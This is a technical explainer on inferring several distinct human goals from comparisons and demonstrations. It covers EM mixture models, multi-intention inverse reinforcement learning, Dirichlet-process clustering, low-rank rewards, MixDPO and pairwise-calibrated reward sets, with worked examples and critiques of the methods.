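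Suppose EM starts with two modes near the tidiness goal and one halfway between speed and gentleness. The halfway mode gives a 50% chance of accepting the cost, whether for speed or for gentleness. It fits a typical member of the speed group badly, but over a trillion times better than the tidiness modes do. EM therefore keeps both the speed and gentleness groups assigned to the halfway mode, and the other two modes stay near the tidiness goal.

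Pooling makes this trap harder to escape. With 30 answers per person, almost everyone's γ is close to 0 or 1, so the duplicate mode gets no answers from the speed group that could pull it towards their goal. With fewer answers, the assignments would be less certain and the modes could move more easily.

A common remedy is to run EM from many different starts and keep the solution that gives the data the highest probability. In the example, the average log-probability per person is −10.9 for the correct solution and −15.3 for the bad one, so the correct one would be easy to pick. If each start uses the answers of three random people, 22% of starts include one person from each group, and 19 starts give a 99% chance of at least one such start. If the groups made up 60%, 35% and 5% of people, the same chance would require 71 starts.

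That many restarts would take a lot of compute if each mode is a language model. Chidambaram and colleagues instead start EM from the K-means groups. They acknowledge that EM is still sensitive to where it starts and may stop at a saddle point, a solution that isn't even locally the best. They suggest starting from annotators' demographics or a language model's guesses, but didn't test either. It might take less compute to run the restarts with small reward functions on a frozen model and train full language models only for the best solution.

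Li and colleagues start every mode as the same base model with equal shares. In exact EM, the modes would then stay identical. Their method does separate the modes, presumably because the small sets of parameters it trains for each one differ randomly. Their theorem about longer rankings concerns whether the data determine the modes, so it would not guarantee that EM finds them.

Joint methods can also collapse, meaning that one reward function takes over nearly all the data. Shen and colleagues try to prevent this with a penalty that pulls the shares for each prompt towards equality. Their results suggest that the reward functions specialise, but the penalty doesn't prevent duplicates, because several copies of one reward function with equal shares would have the lowest possible penalty.

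The penalty can also exaggerate small groups. If answers identified the mode with certainty, the penalty, at the strength Shen and colleagues use, would raise a true share of 10% to a fitted share of 21%, and 5% to 16%. They don't prove that the penalty leads to the right modes.

### Rare modes and similar modes

EM needs strong evidence before it assigns an answer to a rare mode. Suppose 95% of people share Ana's goal and 5% share Ben's. If someone chooses the bottom shelf over the top one once, the probability that they share Ben's goal is only 28%, even if the learner knows both reward functions. The other 72% is the probability that they share Ana's goal and made a mistake. Three such choices by the same person raise the probability that they share Ben's goal to 95%.

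Experiments have hardly tested whether joint methods can find small groups. In the tests by Chidambaram and colleagues, the smallest group made up 15% of annotators. Myers and colleagues drew their simulated experts' shares at random, so some experts must have been rare, but the paper reports only averages. MaxMin-RLHF protects small groups when it trains the final language model, which helps only if the earlier clustering has found them.

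When two goals are similar, EM becomes slow. In the example with 600 comparisons from a speed group and 400 from a gentleness group, both goals explain half of the comparisons. Suppose the learner knows both goals but starts with a share of 80% for speed. It divides the comparisons that both goals explain according to its current guess, so

new share = 0.3 + 0.5 × old share.

The error halves each round, so the share falls from 80% to 70%, then 65%, and approaches 60%. If the goals were only 30 degrees apart, they would agree on 83% of comparisons, and each round would remove only a sixth of the error. Reducing the error from 20 points to 1 would then take 17 rounds instead of 5. A developer who stopped when the share changed by less than 2 points per round would still have an error of about 10 points.

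Pooling each person's answers makes EM much faster and more accurate from a good start, though it also locks EM into a bad one. If each person answers ten questions without error, two goals 30 degrees apart agree on all ten for only 16% of people, so each round of EM removes 84% of the error.

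## Can several goals be recovered from demonstrations instead of comparisons?

A demonstration contains many choices by one person, with no need to ask extra questions. Someone driving across a city makes dozens of choices in a row, usually with one goal in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from records of such behaviour, called trajectories, which list the states (situations) a person was in and the action they took in each.

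The usual model of how people act resembles Bradley-Terry. People choose an action partly for what it leads to, so the model first calculates Q(s, a), the total reward someone can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The probability of the action is

π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β · Q(s, b)) over all actions b],

where β measures how consistently people choose. With two actions and β = 1, this is Bradley-Terry with Q in place of the reward.

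The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of these probabilities, so each step adds evidence about the goal, just as each answer from the same person does. Suppose a hurried driver takes the faster road at 70% of junctions, a timid driver does so at 30%, and the two types are equally common. After seven fast choices and three slow ones, the probability that the driver is hurried is 97%.

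A trajectory also links choices made in different places, much as a long ranking links comparisons, so trajectories can distinguish populations that anonymous pairs can't.

### Clustering whole trajectories

Babeş-Vroman and three colleagues published the first EM method for recovering several goals from demonstrations in 2011. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes it in detail. The developer sets the number of clusters, and each cluster starts with a random share and random weights on known features. EM then runs as usual, treating each trajectory as one data point. Refitting the weights is much slower than with comparisons, because every change to them requires recalculating Q for the whole environment.

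In the first test, two simulated people crossed a grid of 25 squares with puddles in the middle. One avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The method received 12 unlabeled paths, five from the first person and seven from the second, and could use up to five clusters. It found two distinct behaviors and three duplicates of them, so the number of clusters in use did not match the number of goals. Ambiguous paths got intermediate probabilities. After one round, for example, the method gave one of the second person's paths a 30% probability of being the first person's.

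In the second test, a person drove a simulated car on a highway in four styles. In each style, the driver either avoided collisions or caused them, and either avoided the roadside or didn't mind it. The person made three trips of 60 steps in each style. The method then used one more trip, by a driver who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, to learn to drive the same way. The value of its driving was 0.32 lower than that driver's, compared with 1.45 lower for a single reward function fitted to all 12 trips.

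Vroman also tried six other ways of fitting each cluster. Four of them did worse than the single reward function, with shortfalls of 1.50 to 1.78, so clustering helped only when the fitting method was good enough. The evaluation covered only one of the four styles.

To act on a new trajectory, the method averages the clusters' rewards, weighting each by the probability that the trajectory belongs to that cluster. This is almost the same as choosing one cluster when the evidence is clear, but otherwise the result is a compromise that may not suit any of the goals.

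### A better starting point

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, reduce the computation by starting EM from a better initial guess. They add up the features along each trajectory, such as the kilometres of highway, and use K-means to group trajectories with similar totals. EM then starts with one reward function per group. The starting weights are either the group's average feature totals or the result of fitting a reward function to the group.

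They tested this on simulated walkers who each preferred one of three types of ground. Each test used 100 trajectories and was repeated in 100 random worlds. The reward error below is the value lost by acting on the recovered rewards, after matching them to the true ones as favourably as possible.

| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Time | Clustering error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted to each group | 3.4 | 33 s | 0.03 | 3.70 |
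| Average features of each group | 5.1 | 22 s | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 137 s | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels, no EM | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The average −log P of new trajectories was 19.65 with fitted starts and 20.05 with random ones. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that EM has many solutions that are almost equally probable but differ greatly in quality. If so, running EM from many starts and keeping the most probable solution would be unreliable. But these figures are presumably averages per trajectory, since they are too small to be totals. A difference of 0.4 per trajectory adds up to 40 over 100 trajectories, which would be decisive between two solutions for the same data. The averages combine 100 different worlds, however, so we can't tell from them how close the competing solutions were in any one world.

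The method works best when trajectories with different goals have clearly different feature totals. Snoswell and colleagues prove that, under this and some other conditions, EM would hardly change the starting solution. EM is therefore guaranteed to finish quickly, but the goals it recovers could still be wrong.

They also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, where the feature totals overlapped substantially. A separate clustering of the totals suggested about three groups. Starting from fitted rewards reduced the running time from 198 minutes to 68, but starting from average features increased it to 243. Some of the recovered reward functions differed in which part of the city they favoured. Feature totals also depend on where a trip starts and ends, so this kind of grouping could separate trips by passengers' destinations instead of drivers' goals.

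### When the goal changes along the way

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015), Nguyen, Low and Jaillet argued that one trajectory can have several goals. For example, a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch may change route when a toll comes into effect. In their model, the agent can switch from one reward function to another, with a probability that depends on the state and can also depend on recorded conditions such as a taxi's speed. EM then estimates the goal at each step.

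For example, suppose a mouse in a maze wants either to drink or to leave. At each junction it turns towards its current goal 80% of the time, and its goal has a 10% chance of changing between junctions. We know the mouse wants to drink at first, but then it turns towards the exit three times. The probability that it now wants to leave is 31% after the first turn, 68% after the second and 88% after the third. Later turns also change the estimate of the mouse's earlier goals. After all three, the probability that it already wanted to leave at the first turn is 69%.

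Nguyen and colleagues applied their method to 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination. They used two reward functions because a trial with three produced two similar ones. One favoured driving directly to the destination, and the other a detour along particular roads. Drivers on the detour were more likely to switch to the direct goal at higher speeds. A version that allowed only one goal per trip found two variants of the direct goal and missed the detour.

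The switching model also gave the trips a higher probability. However, Nguyen and colleagues scored both models on all 59 trips, including those used for fitting. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect the switching model's greater flexibility.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) studied mice that switch between goals. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the chance of switching depends only on the current goal. One version requires a model of how actions change the state, while another learns from the recorded behaviour alone.

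They first analysed mice in a labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points, using 200 trajectories from thirsty mice and 207 from mice with free access to water. They chose the number of goals using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a good fit but penalises extra parameters. Two goals gave the best BIC for each group. The thirsty mice mostly headed for the water and later for the exit, while the others explored before heading for the exit.

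In the second dataset, nine mice chose between two spouts over 64 sessions. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the researchers switched which one whenever a mouse was doing well. BIC supported either two or three goals, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because the result was easier to interpret biologically. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under the goal they called exploitation, 64% under disengagement and 56% under exploration. But these may be three strategies for one goal. A mouse that chooses at random after an error may want water as much as before but be paying less attention.

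Zhu and colleagues also conclude that animals switch goals abruptly, because their method predicted behaviour better than one in which rewards change smoothly. But in their simulation, their method did better even when both methods had only one goal, so part of its advantage may come from how it fits each reward function.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if a method assigns every step to the right mode, behaviour doesn't fully determine that mode's rewards. Suppose a driver can go from A to D through B or through C. The two stages through B have rewards of −2 and −3, and those through C have −4 and −2, so the route through B is better by 1. Adding 10 to the reward for reaching B and subtracting 10 from the reward for leaving it changes the stages through B to 8 and −13, which still add up to −5. Every choice has the same probability as before, but the driver now appears to value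 reaching B for its own sake.

The difference matters if circumstances change. If a taxi could end its trip anywhere, the original rewards would keep it at A, since every stage has a negative reward, while the altered rewards would send it to B to stop there.

Comparisons leave one constant undetermined in each mode's reward function, whereas demonstrations can leave one undetermined for every state. In the equations that Zhu and colleagues use, behaviour determines how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not the general level of reward in that state. With 127 states and two goals, the method has to choose values for 254 undetermined numbers.

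Maps of two modes' rewards can therefore differ without affecting behaviour. Comparing the behaviour the rewards produce is safer, and Snoswell and colleagues do this by treating two reward functions as equal if they have the same best policies.

Known features reduce the ambiguity, because a bonus for reaching B is possible only if some combination of features singles B out. But some ambiguity remains if, for example, all the fast roads are highways, because a driver's route then can't show whether they like speed or highways. Separating the modes can also leave each one with data from fewer places. If the drivers with one goal never use the highway, their trips contain little evidence of how they would drive on it.

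### Students, hospitals and imperfect demonstrations

Schools and hospitals can't easily let a half-trained system try out decisions on people. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) tests methods that learn only from existing records. One of them, EM-EDM, clusters trajectories with EM and fits a policy to each cluster without an explicit reward function, so it doesn't need to know how actions change a student's or patient's state. Islam treats the clusters as having different reward functions, but the method only shows that behavior differs between them.

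The main data came from a computer tutor for probability. Before each problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, work on it with the tutor or watch a worked solution. Islam grouped 53 students into four clusters of 25, 13, 11 and 4, choosing the number by adding clusters until one was empty or the fit barely changed. EM-EDM predicted 79.5% of choices correctly, compared with 73.7% for a single policy. In a stricter test, EM-EDM learned five clusters from 24 students and predicted the choices of 29 students in a later semester with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for the single policy.

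The students' true rewards were unknown, so the main evidence for separate goals is that the clusters predicted students' choices accurately. That evidence is weaker if Islam assigned the later students to clusters by the EM formula, because the formula uses the same choices being predicted. The four clusters also did not differ significantly in test scores or study time.

On decisions about preventing septic shock, EM-EDM beat the single policy on all four measures in one hospital dataset, but on only two of the four in each of two smaller datasets.

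A 2025 method called THEMES allows goals to change within a trajectory. It divides each trajectory into segments with similar patterns in the student's state and clusters these segments by the decisions in them. It then infers rewards over the clusters to improve the divisions, and repeats. THEMES learned from 18 students and predicted choices in a later semester with an AUC of 0.899, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it did better than EM-EDM. But a new segment may not mean a new goal, because a student who works alone on easy problems and asks for help with hard ones may want the same thing throughout.

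All of these methods assume that people act nearly optimally for their goals. If someone tries to avoid puddles but often steps in them, the inferred goal may not include avoiding puddles. To meet this assumption, Islam selected the 53 students from a group of 128 based on their scores and improvement. But Islam also suggests that some students mainly want to finish quickly or aren't trying to learn, and this selection probably removes many of them before clustering.

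HALIDE, a 2026 method in the dissertation, keeps the weaker students' trajectories but gives more weight to students who learned more. Adding these trajectories without weights made the results worse, but adding them with weights improved predictions for other semesters. The method still assumes that every student's goal is to learn.

Islam's latest method, CCHAL, adds comparisons to the demonstrations. It uses the Bradley-Terry rule to train a reward function that scores successful trajectories above failed ones. These comparisons come from recorded outcomes, though, so they apply one definition of success to everyone.

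## What if the number of goals is unknown, or preferences vary continuously?

Most joint methods require the developer to fix the number of modes first, but the developer doesn't know that number. The developer can't choose it by comparing fit to the training data, because adding a mode never makes the best fit worse. Any mixture with three modes is equivalent to a mixture with four in which the fourth has a share of zero.

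### Choosing the number of modes

The simplest way to choose the number of modes is to fit mixtures with different numbers to part of the data and compare the probabilities they assign to the rest. In the example of three equal groups answering 30 questions about battery power, one group accepted the extra use mainly for speed, one for gentleness and one for tidiness. With plenty of data, one mode gives a new person's answers an average log-probability of −19.7, two modes give −15.3 and three give −10.9. A fourth mode can only duplicate one of the others or fit chance patterns, so it predicts new people's answers no better and usually slightly worse.

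A penalty for extra parameters avoids setting data aside. The Bayesian information criterion, which Zhu and colleagues used for their mice, is

BIC = (number of parameters) · ln n − 2 · (log-probability of the data),

where n is the number of data points and lower values are better. In the battery example, each extra mode adds 30 probabilities and one share. With 100 people, it must therefore raise the total log-probability by at least 31 · ln(100) / 2 = 71 to be worth including. Going from two modes to three raises it by about 440. But if we count the 3,000 answers as the data points instead of the 100 people, the threshold becomes 124, and the formula doesn't settle which count is right. It is also of little use for a neural network, whose number of weights says little about how flexibly it fits the data.

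Both criteria count patterns of answering, and there may be more patterns than goals. If people share a goal but differ in reliability, and each answers many questions, two modes will predict new answers better than one. A developer should therefore check whether two modes rank the options differently before calling them two goals.

### A test with the wrong number

Myers and colleagues tested what happens when the learner is set to fit the wrong number of goals. They simulated five reward functions over 1,110 options with three features each, and collected rankings of six options at a time. They set the learner to fit one, three, five or seven modes, and ran each setting 100 times. They scored it by how well it predicted new rankings, because the error in the weights is undefined when the number of learned modes differs from the true number.

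The models with five and seven modes did best, but only the one-mode model was significantly worse. Extra modes therefore did little harm to prediction, probably in part because the method averages its predictions over many posterior samples instead of using a single best fit. Three modes can also predict preferences fairly well when there are only three features.

The same result makes it hard to determine how many goals there are. Myers and colleagues suggest that fitting different numbers of modes could reveal the true number, but in their test the results for three, five and seven modes were too close to tell apart.

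Fitting too few modes has different consequences from fitting too many once someone acts on them. With too few, at least one mode is a compromise, such as the one halfway between speed and gentleness. With too many, several modes may be near-copies, as when Vroman's five clusters contained two behaviours and three duplicates. Duplicates are easy to merge afterwards if there is enough data to see that they match, but splitting a compromise requires a new fit. It is therefore safer to start with too many modes when data are plentiful, but with little data each extra mode leaves fewer answers for fitting the others.

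### Letting the data open new clusters

A Dirichlet process removes the fixed limit on the number of goals because it is a prior over ways of grouping data that allows any number of groups. In 2012, Choi and Kim used it to infer an unknown number of reward functions from demonstrations, with each reward a weighted sum of known features. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks.

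The prior follows a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who tend to join busy tables. Suppose M − 1 demonstrations already have clusters, and cluster k holds M_k of them. The next demonstration joins

- cluster k with probability M_k / (M − 1 + α)
- a new cluster with probability α / (M − 1 + α)

where α, the concentration parameter, controls how readily new clusters open. The learner multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the demonstration under that cluster's reward function, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

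For example, six drivers are in a hurried cluster, three are in a timid one, and α is 1. Before we look at the tenth driver's route, the probability that the driver belongs to the hurried cluster is 60%, to the timid cluster 30%, and to a new cluster 10%. The route contains ten choices between two roads. The hurried and timid clusters always prefer opposite roads, and each gives its preferred road a probability of 90%. The new cluster has an untrained reward function that gives every road a probability of 50%.

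If the driver takes the hurried road eight times out of ten, the probability of a new cluster falls to 4%. If the driver takes it five times, the route has a probability of 0.000006 under either existing cluster and 0.001 under the new one, so the probability of a new cluster rises to 95%. This driver might have a third goal, such as scenic roads, or might be choosing at random.

α matters less when demonstrations are long. Raising it from 1 to 10 makes a new cluster ten times as likely relative to the existing ones, which has about the same effect as one more choice that goes against an existing cluster.

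Bighashdel and colleagues use one network with a shared base and a small separate part for each goal. For each demonstration, their algorithm adds a temporary new cluster as an option, then draws the demonstration's cluster at random from the probabilities above. It then deletes any empty clusters and updates the rewards. A second version saves computation by proposing a cluster from the prior and accepting or rejecting it according to how well it explains the demonstration. The team reports better results than two earlier methods, including Choi and Kim's, but all three benchmarks were simulated.

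One weak point is the untrained reward function. In an exact Dirichlet process, the probability of a demonstration under a new cluster is an average over all the reward functions the prior allows. A single randomly initialized reward function can give a much higher or lower probability than that average, so whether a new cluster opens depends partly on chance.

According to Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, nonparametric clustering can also produce many clusters with only a few demonstrations each. Every new cluster requires fitting another reward function. To limit the computation, they resample the assignments, which removes clusters with little support, and update each reward function by only one small step before clustering again.

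Under the prior, the expected number of clusters grows with the number of demonstrations. With α = 1, the average before looking at any behaviour is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 5.2 for 100 demonstrations and 9.8 for 10,000. This growth is reasonable if a larger sample of people contains more rare goals. But if everyone has one of three goals, the extra clusters are spurious, and a developer shouldn't treat the final number of clusters as the number of goals.

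Rajasekaran and colleagues add that separate clusters may mean the model is missing a feature. Suppose every driver avoids the road past a school when children arrive and leave. If the model doesn't include the time of day, the trips will seem to come from two goals, one that avoids the road and one that doesn't. Adding the time of day would merge the two clusters.

### When people differ by degree

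All these methods assume that there is a definite number of distinct goals. But people may differ by degree, with some caring a little more about speed and others a little less, and no gap that separates them into groups.

Suppose people's weights on speed and gentleness point in directions spread evenly over the 90 degrees between pure speed and pure gentleness. If we divide this range into M equal slices and use the middle of each slice as a mode, people will be 22.5/M degrees from their mode on average. If differences between the options are also spread evenly in all directions, a mode mispredicts 1/(8M) of its members' choices, which is 12.5% for one mode, 6.3% for two and 2.5% for five. Every added mode improves the predictions, so the best number depends on how much data there is to fit them. The modes are still useful as a summary, but the boundaries between them are arbitrary.

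In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) also object to sorting people into groups, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

### Rewards built from a few shared ones

A low-rank reward model lets everyone have a different goal without fitting each one from scratch. Bose and colleagues introduced a version for language models in *LoRe* (2025). As Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, sets it out, the reward function of person n is

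r_n = w_n1 · v₁ + w_n2 · v₂ + … + w_nK · v_K,

where v₁ to v_K are reward functions shared by everyone and the w's are that person's weights. The shared rewards are K outputs of one network. The learner fits them and all the weights together, by maximising the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded comparisons. It therefore has to know which person made each comparison.

For example, suppose the first shared reward gives 3 to the fast way of moving the banana, 2 to the steady way and 0 to the slow way, while the second gives them 0, 2 and 3.

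| Person | Weights | Fast | Steady | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Eli | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Femi | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Eli likes the steady way best, though neither shared reward ranks it first. A mixture with only Dana's and Femi's goals would have no mode that suits him. The two shared rewards can represent the preferences of all three people and of anyone whose preferences fall between theirs.

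A mixture of discrete modes is the special case in which each person has a weight of 1 on one shared reward and 0 on the rest. In the general case, the developer still has to choose K, the number of shared rewards, and can use held-out data to do so, but K is no longer the number of goals.

The main advantage is that a new person adds only K unknowns. Freedman cites a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate someone's weights. *LoRe* reports better predictions than its baselines for both people in the training data and new people. Freedman also uses the model to follow changing values. When society's preferences shift, a developer can keep the shared rewards and fit only the weights of a new group of people, provided those rewards can still express what they want.

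The method also assumes that a person's weights never change, so it would average a driver's hurried and unhurried moods.

### Why the shared rewards are nobody's goals

Shared rewards other than v₁ and v₂ can produce exactly the same rewards for Dana, Eli and Femi, so their rewards don't establish that v₁ is a goal of speed and v₂ a goal of caution.

| First shared reward (fast, steady, slow) | Second shared reward | Dana | Eli | Femi |
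|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| 2.4, 2, 0.6 | 0.6, 2, 2.4 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 3, 0, −3 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, −0.3 |

In the first row, the shared rewards are two extremes that nobody holds. In the second, they are Dana's and Femi's own goals. In the third, everyone likes steadiness equally, and people differ only in whether they prefer fast or slow. No comparison by these three people could distinguish between the rows, because every reward gap is the same in every row.

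In general, let W be the table of everyone's weights, V the list of shared rewards and A any invertible K-by-K matrix. Then

W · V = (W · A⁻¹) · (A · V),

so we can replace the shared rewards with A · V and adjust the weights to match. There are infinitely many such matrices.

*LoRe* requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the third row but not the second. With two shared rewards, everyone's reward lies on the line segment between them, and any other two points on the same line fit equally well if everyone's reward lies between them. Freedman drops the restriction so that people can put negative weight on something others value, and notes that the shared rewards aren't inherently interpretable.

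If a person answers enough questions, the data can determine that person's reward gaps. A developer who wants to look for groups should therefore compare the rewards that people's weights produce, and ignore the names of the shared rewards. People can form groups and still vary by degree within them. Freedman simulates people whose weights vary continuously around two centres in each century. In the 21st century, for example, 70% of people belong to a progressive group and 30% to a conservative one. If real people cluster like this, we could fit a low-rank model first and then look for clusters among their rewards.

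### Letting only the strength vary

A more limited approach lets people differ in how strongly they prefer the better option. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from DPO, which multiplies every reward gap by a constant β, often 0.1. MixDPO draws β from a distribution instead:

P(A over B) = the average of σ(β · [r(A) − r(B)]) over the distribution of β.

The distribution is either log-normal or gamma, both of which allow only positive values. Training adjusts both its shape and the language model at the same time. The method doesn't require knowing who gave each answer.

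Varying strength changes the shape of the choice curve. Suppose β is 0.5 for half of the answers and 2 for the other half. With a reward gap of 1, people choose the better option 75% of the time, the same as with a single β of 1.11. With a gap of 4, they choose it 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the single β. Unexpected choices on apparently easy questions are therefore the evidence for varying strength, but careless mistakes and a small group with the opposite goal would produce them too.

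Because β is always positive, everyone is more likely to choose the option with the higher reward r, and no value of β can turn Ana's preferences into Ben's. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

They trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three datasets. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

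| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal β | Gamma β |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The choice of distribution evidently matters as much as the decision to use one. The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, though most of its gains were small. The gamma version produced the 11-point improvement that the paper emphasises, but it also lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's dialogues.

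Imai and colleagues propose the variance of β as a measure of how much preferences differ within a dataset. It fell quickly on Anthropic's dialogues and stayed higher on the other two datasets, which come from more varied annotators. But DPL, which measures a different kind of spread, detected considerable hidden context in Anthropic's dialogues. A low variance of β is therefore weak evidence that people share a goal.

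### Matching the split on every pair

Halpern and colleagues look for a small set of weighted reward functions that matches how people split on each pair of answers. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score that answer higher. They call this pairwise calibration. It is easier to check than recovery of the true goals, which they don't attempt.

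Let the set contain reward functions r₁ to r_k with weights α₁ to α_k that sum to 1. Each one votes for whichever answer it gives the higher reward, so the predicted split is

p̂(A over B) = the sum of α_j over every j with r_j(A) > r_j(B).

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p\*)² over prompts and pairs of answers drawn from a base language model is at most ε. Here p\* is the true share of annotators who prefer A.

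A small set is always enough for approximate calibration. Halpern and colleagues prove that ⌈1/(4ε)⌉ reward functions suffice, however many annotators there are. The proof works like an opinion poll. Draw k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On a pair where a share p\* of all annotators prefer A, the share in the sample has a variance of

p\*(1 − p\*) / k ≤ 1/(4k).

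The average squared error over all possible samples is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample does that well.

The number of reward functions needed depends on the accuracy required. The guaranteed typical error is 18 percentage points with eight reward functions, 10 points with 25, and 5 points with 100. These figures are for the worst case, in which every pair divides people evenly, and a well-chosen set may do much better than a random one.

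The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the set, since nobody observes the annotators' full reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every split, so no known method is fast for all large problems.

Another theorem allows a developer to remove members with extreme views, meaning those that disagree with the population far more than the best single reward function does, with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak on contested data. In one of the datasets, only 63% of annotators agree with the majority on an average pair, so even the best single function disagrees with about 37% of answers. To count as extreme, a member would have to disagree at least twice as often, and the theorem then permits removing well over half the total weight.

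### Members fitted one at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues fit the reward functions one after another. They fit the first to the observed splits and each later one to the residual, which is the observed split minus the split that the current set predicts. The earlier reward functions stay fixed, but after each addition the method recalculates all the weights to minimise the error.

This resembles greedy extraction, which failed because a wrong first goal spoiled everything after it. This method is much safer because it deletes no data, which lets later members correct earlier members' errors. A useless member can get a weight of zero, so with the best weights, adding a member never raises the error on the training data. The order in which members are added matters only if the total comes out wrong.

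The example in which 60% of people care only about speed and 40% care only about gentleness shows the difference. Suppose the first member is the speed goal. Its typical error is 28 points, because it predicts a unanimous vote on the half of pairs where people split 60 to 40. As in greedy extraction, a range of directions then fits the residual equally well. Suppose the learner again picks the tilted goal, which nobody holds.

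With the best weights, 73% for speed and 27% for the tilted goal, the error falls to 16 points. The gentleness goal best fits the residual, so it becomes the third member. Choosing the weights again gives 60% to speed, 40% to gentleness and nothing to the tilted goal, and every split now matches. A developer who stopped at two members would have a better match than with one, but would be wrong to treat the tilted goal as anyone's actual goal.

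Even if a set of goals matches the feedback perfectly, people may not hold those goals. Suppose half of the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. People then split evenly on every pair of answers. A set whose two members rank the answers B, A, C and C, A, B also produces these even splits, although nobody holds either ranking. If a system picked a member at random for each request and gave its top-ranked answer, it would give B half the time, though B is nobody's favourite, and would never give A.

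Halpern and colleagues accept this, since any calibrated set serves their purpose. They also point out that matching people's favourites among three or more answers would require richer data than pairwise comparisons.

The paper's definition of calibration also counts mistakes as preferences. If everyone shared Ana's goal, 27% of them would still choose the middle shelf over the top one by mistake. A calibrated set would then have to give 27% of its weight to members that rank the middle shelf higher. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that each annotator has fixed preferences and reports them without error.

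The experiments used sets of eight reward functions, all based on the language model Llama-3-8B, and four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. In one dataset, the judgements came from other reward models instead of people. The method can be used without knowing who gave each judgement, but it needs more than one judgement on each pair, which many feedback datasets lack.

On all four datasets, two to four members matched the splits on new prompts better than any single reward function that votes for one answer could. The improvement levelled off at around six members. This baseline is easy to beat, however, because a single voter always predicts 100% or 0%. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, its squared error is at least 0.137, while predicting 50% gives an error of 0.017. A reward function and its exact opposite, with equal weights, predict 50% on every pair, so on the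 most contested data, two members could beat the baseline without learning anything about people's preferences. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that outputs probabilities would have been a stronger baseline.

The researchers also had the members rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that their rankings differed, though least on a small dataset of summaries. Some difference is expected because each new member learns from what the others got wrong. These differences make the set useful for offering people a range of answers, but members can differ without resembling any group of annotators.

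## How can anyone check that the recovered goals are real?

A set of goals can match people's answers even if nobody holds those goals, so checking them requires information that wasn't used to fit them. Researchers get this information by simulating annotators whose goals they chose, by using rating criteria or simulated people to stand in for groups with different goals, or by collecting feedback from real people and recording who gave each answer. The right answer becomes less certain as the test gets closer to real people.

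### Planted goals

Researchers who choose the goals themselves can measure errors directly, because they know every reward function, its share of the feedback and which one produced each answer. Myers and colleagues did this with simulated experts, and Li and colleagues did it with groups that ranked lists of integers.

Success on such a test shows that a method can find goals of that kind, with that much data, if people choose as the model assumes. Simulated annotators often follow the same Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce rule that the learner fits, which makes the test easier than real feedback. Researchers can make it harder by giving the annotators a different rule, as Dumoulin and colleagues did. As a control, they can also give every annotator the same goal and vary only how careful the annotators are. If a method still reports two conflicting goals, its results on real data are weak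 evidence that people's goals differ.

Researchers can also assign goals to real people, as Myers and colleagues did with the hidden instructions in their lunar lander study. They used the rankings to test predictions, but the same design could show whether rankings made under one instruction end up in one mode. The rankings would contain real human mistakes, and researchers would still know the goals, though people may follow an instruction more consistently than they pursue their own goals.

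### Stand-in groups

UltraFeedback, a dataset by Cui and colleagues, ranks the responses to each prompt by four criteria, including helpfulness and truthfulness. Li and colleagues treated each criterion as a group and used only data in which the criteria gave different rankings, which left 4,512 rankings. The correct mode for each ranking is the criterion that produced it.

The criteria clearly conflict in these data. The top and bottom responses have very different helpfulness scores when helpfulness determines the ranking, but nearly the same helpfulness scores when truthfulness determines it. A method that sorts the rankings correctly can therefore separate criteria that conflict. Its accuracy would probably be lower on data that also included prompts on which the criteria agree.

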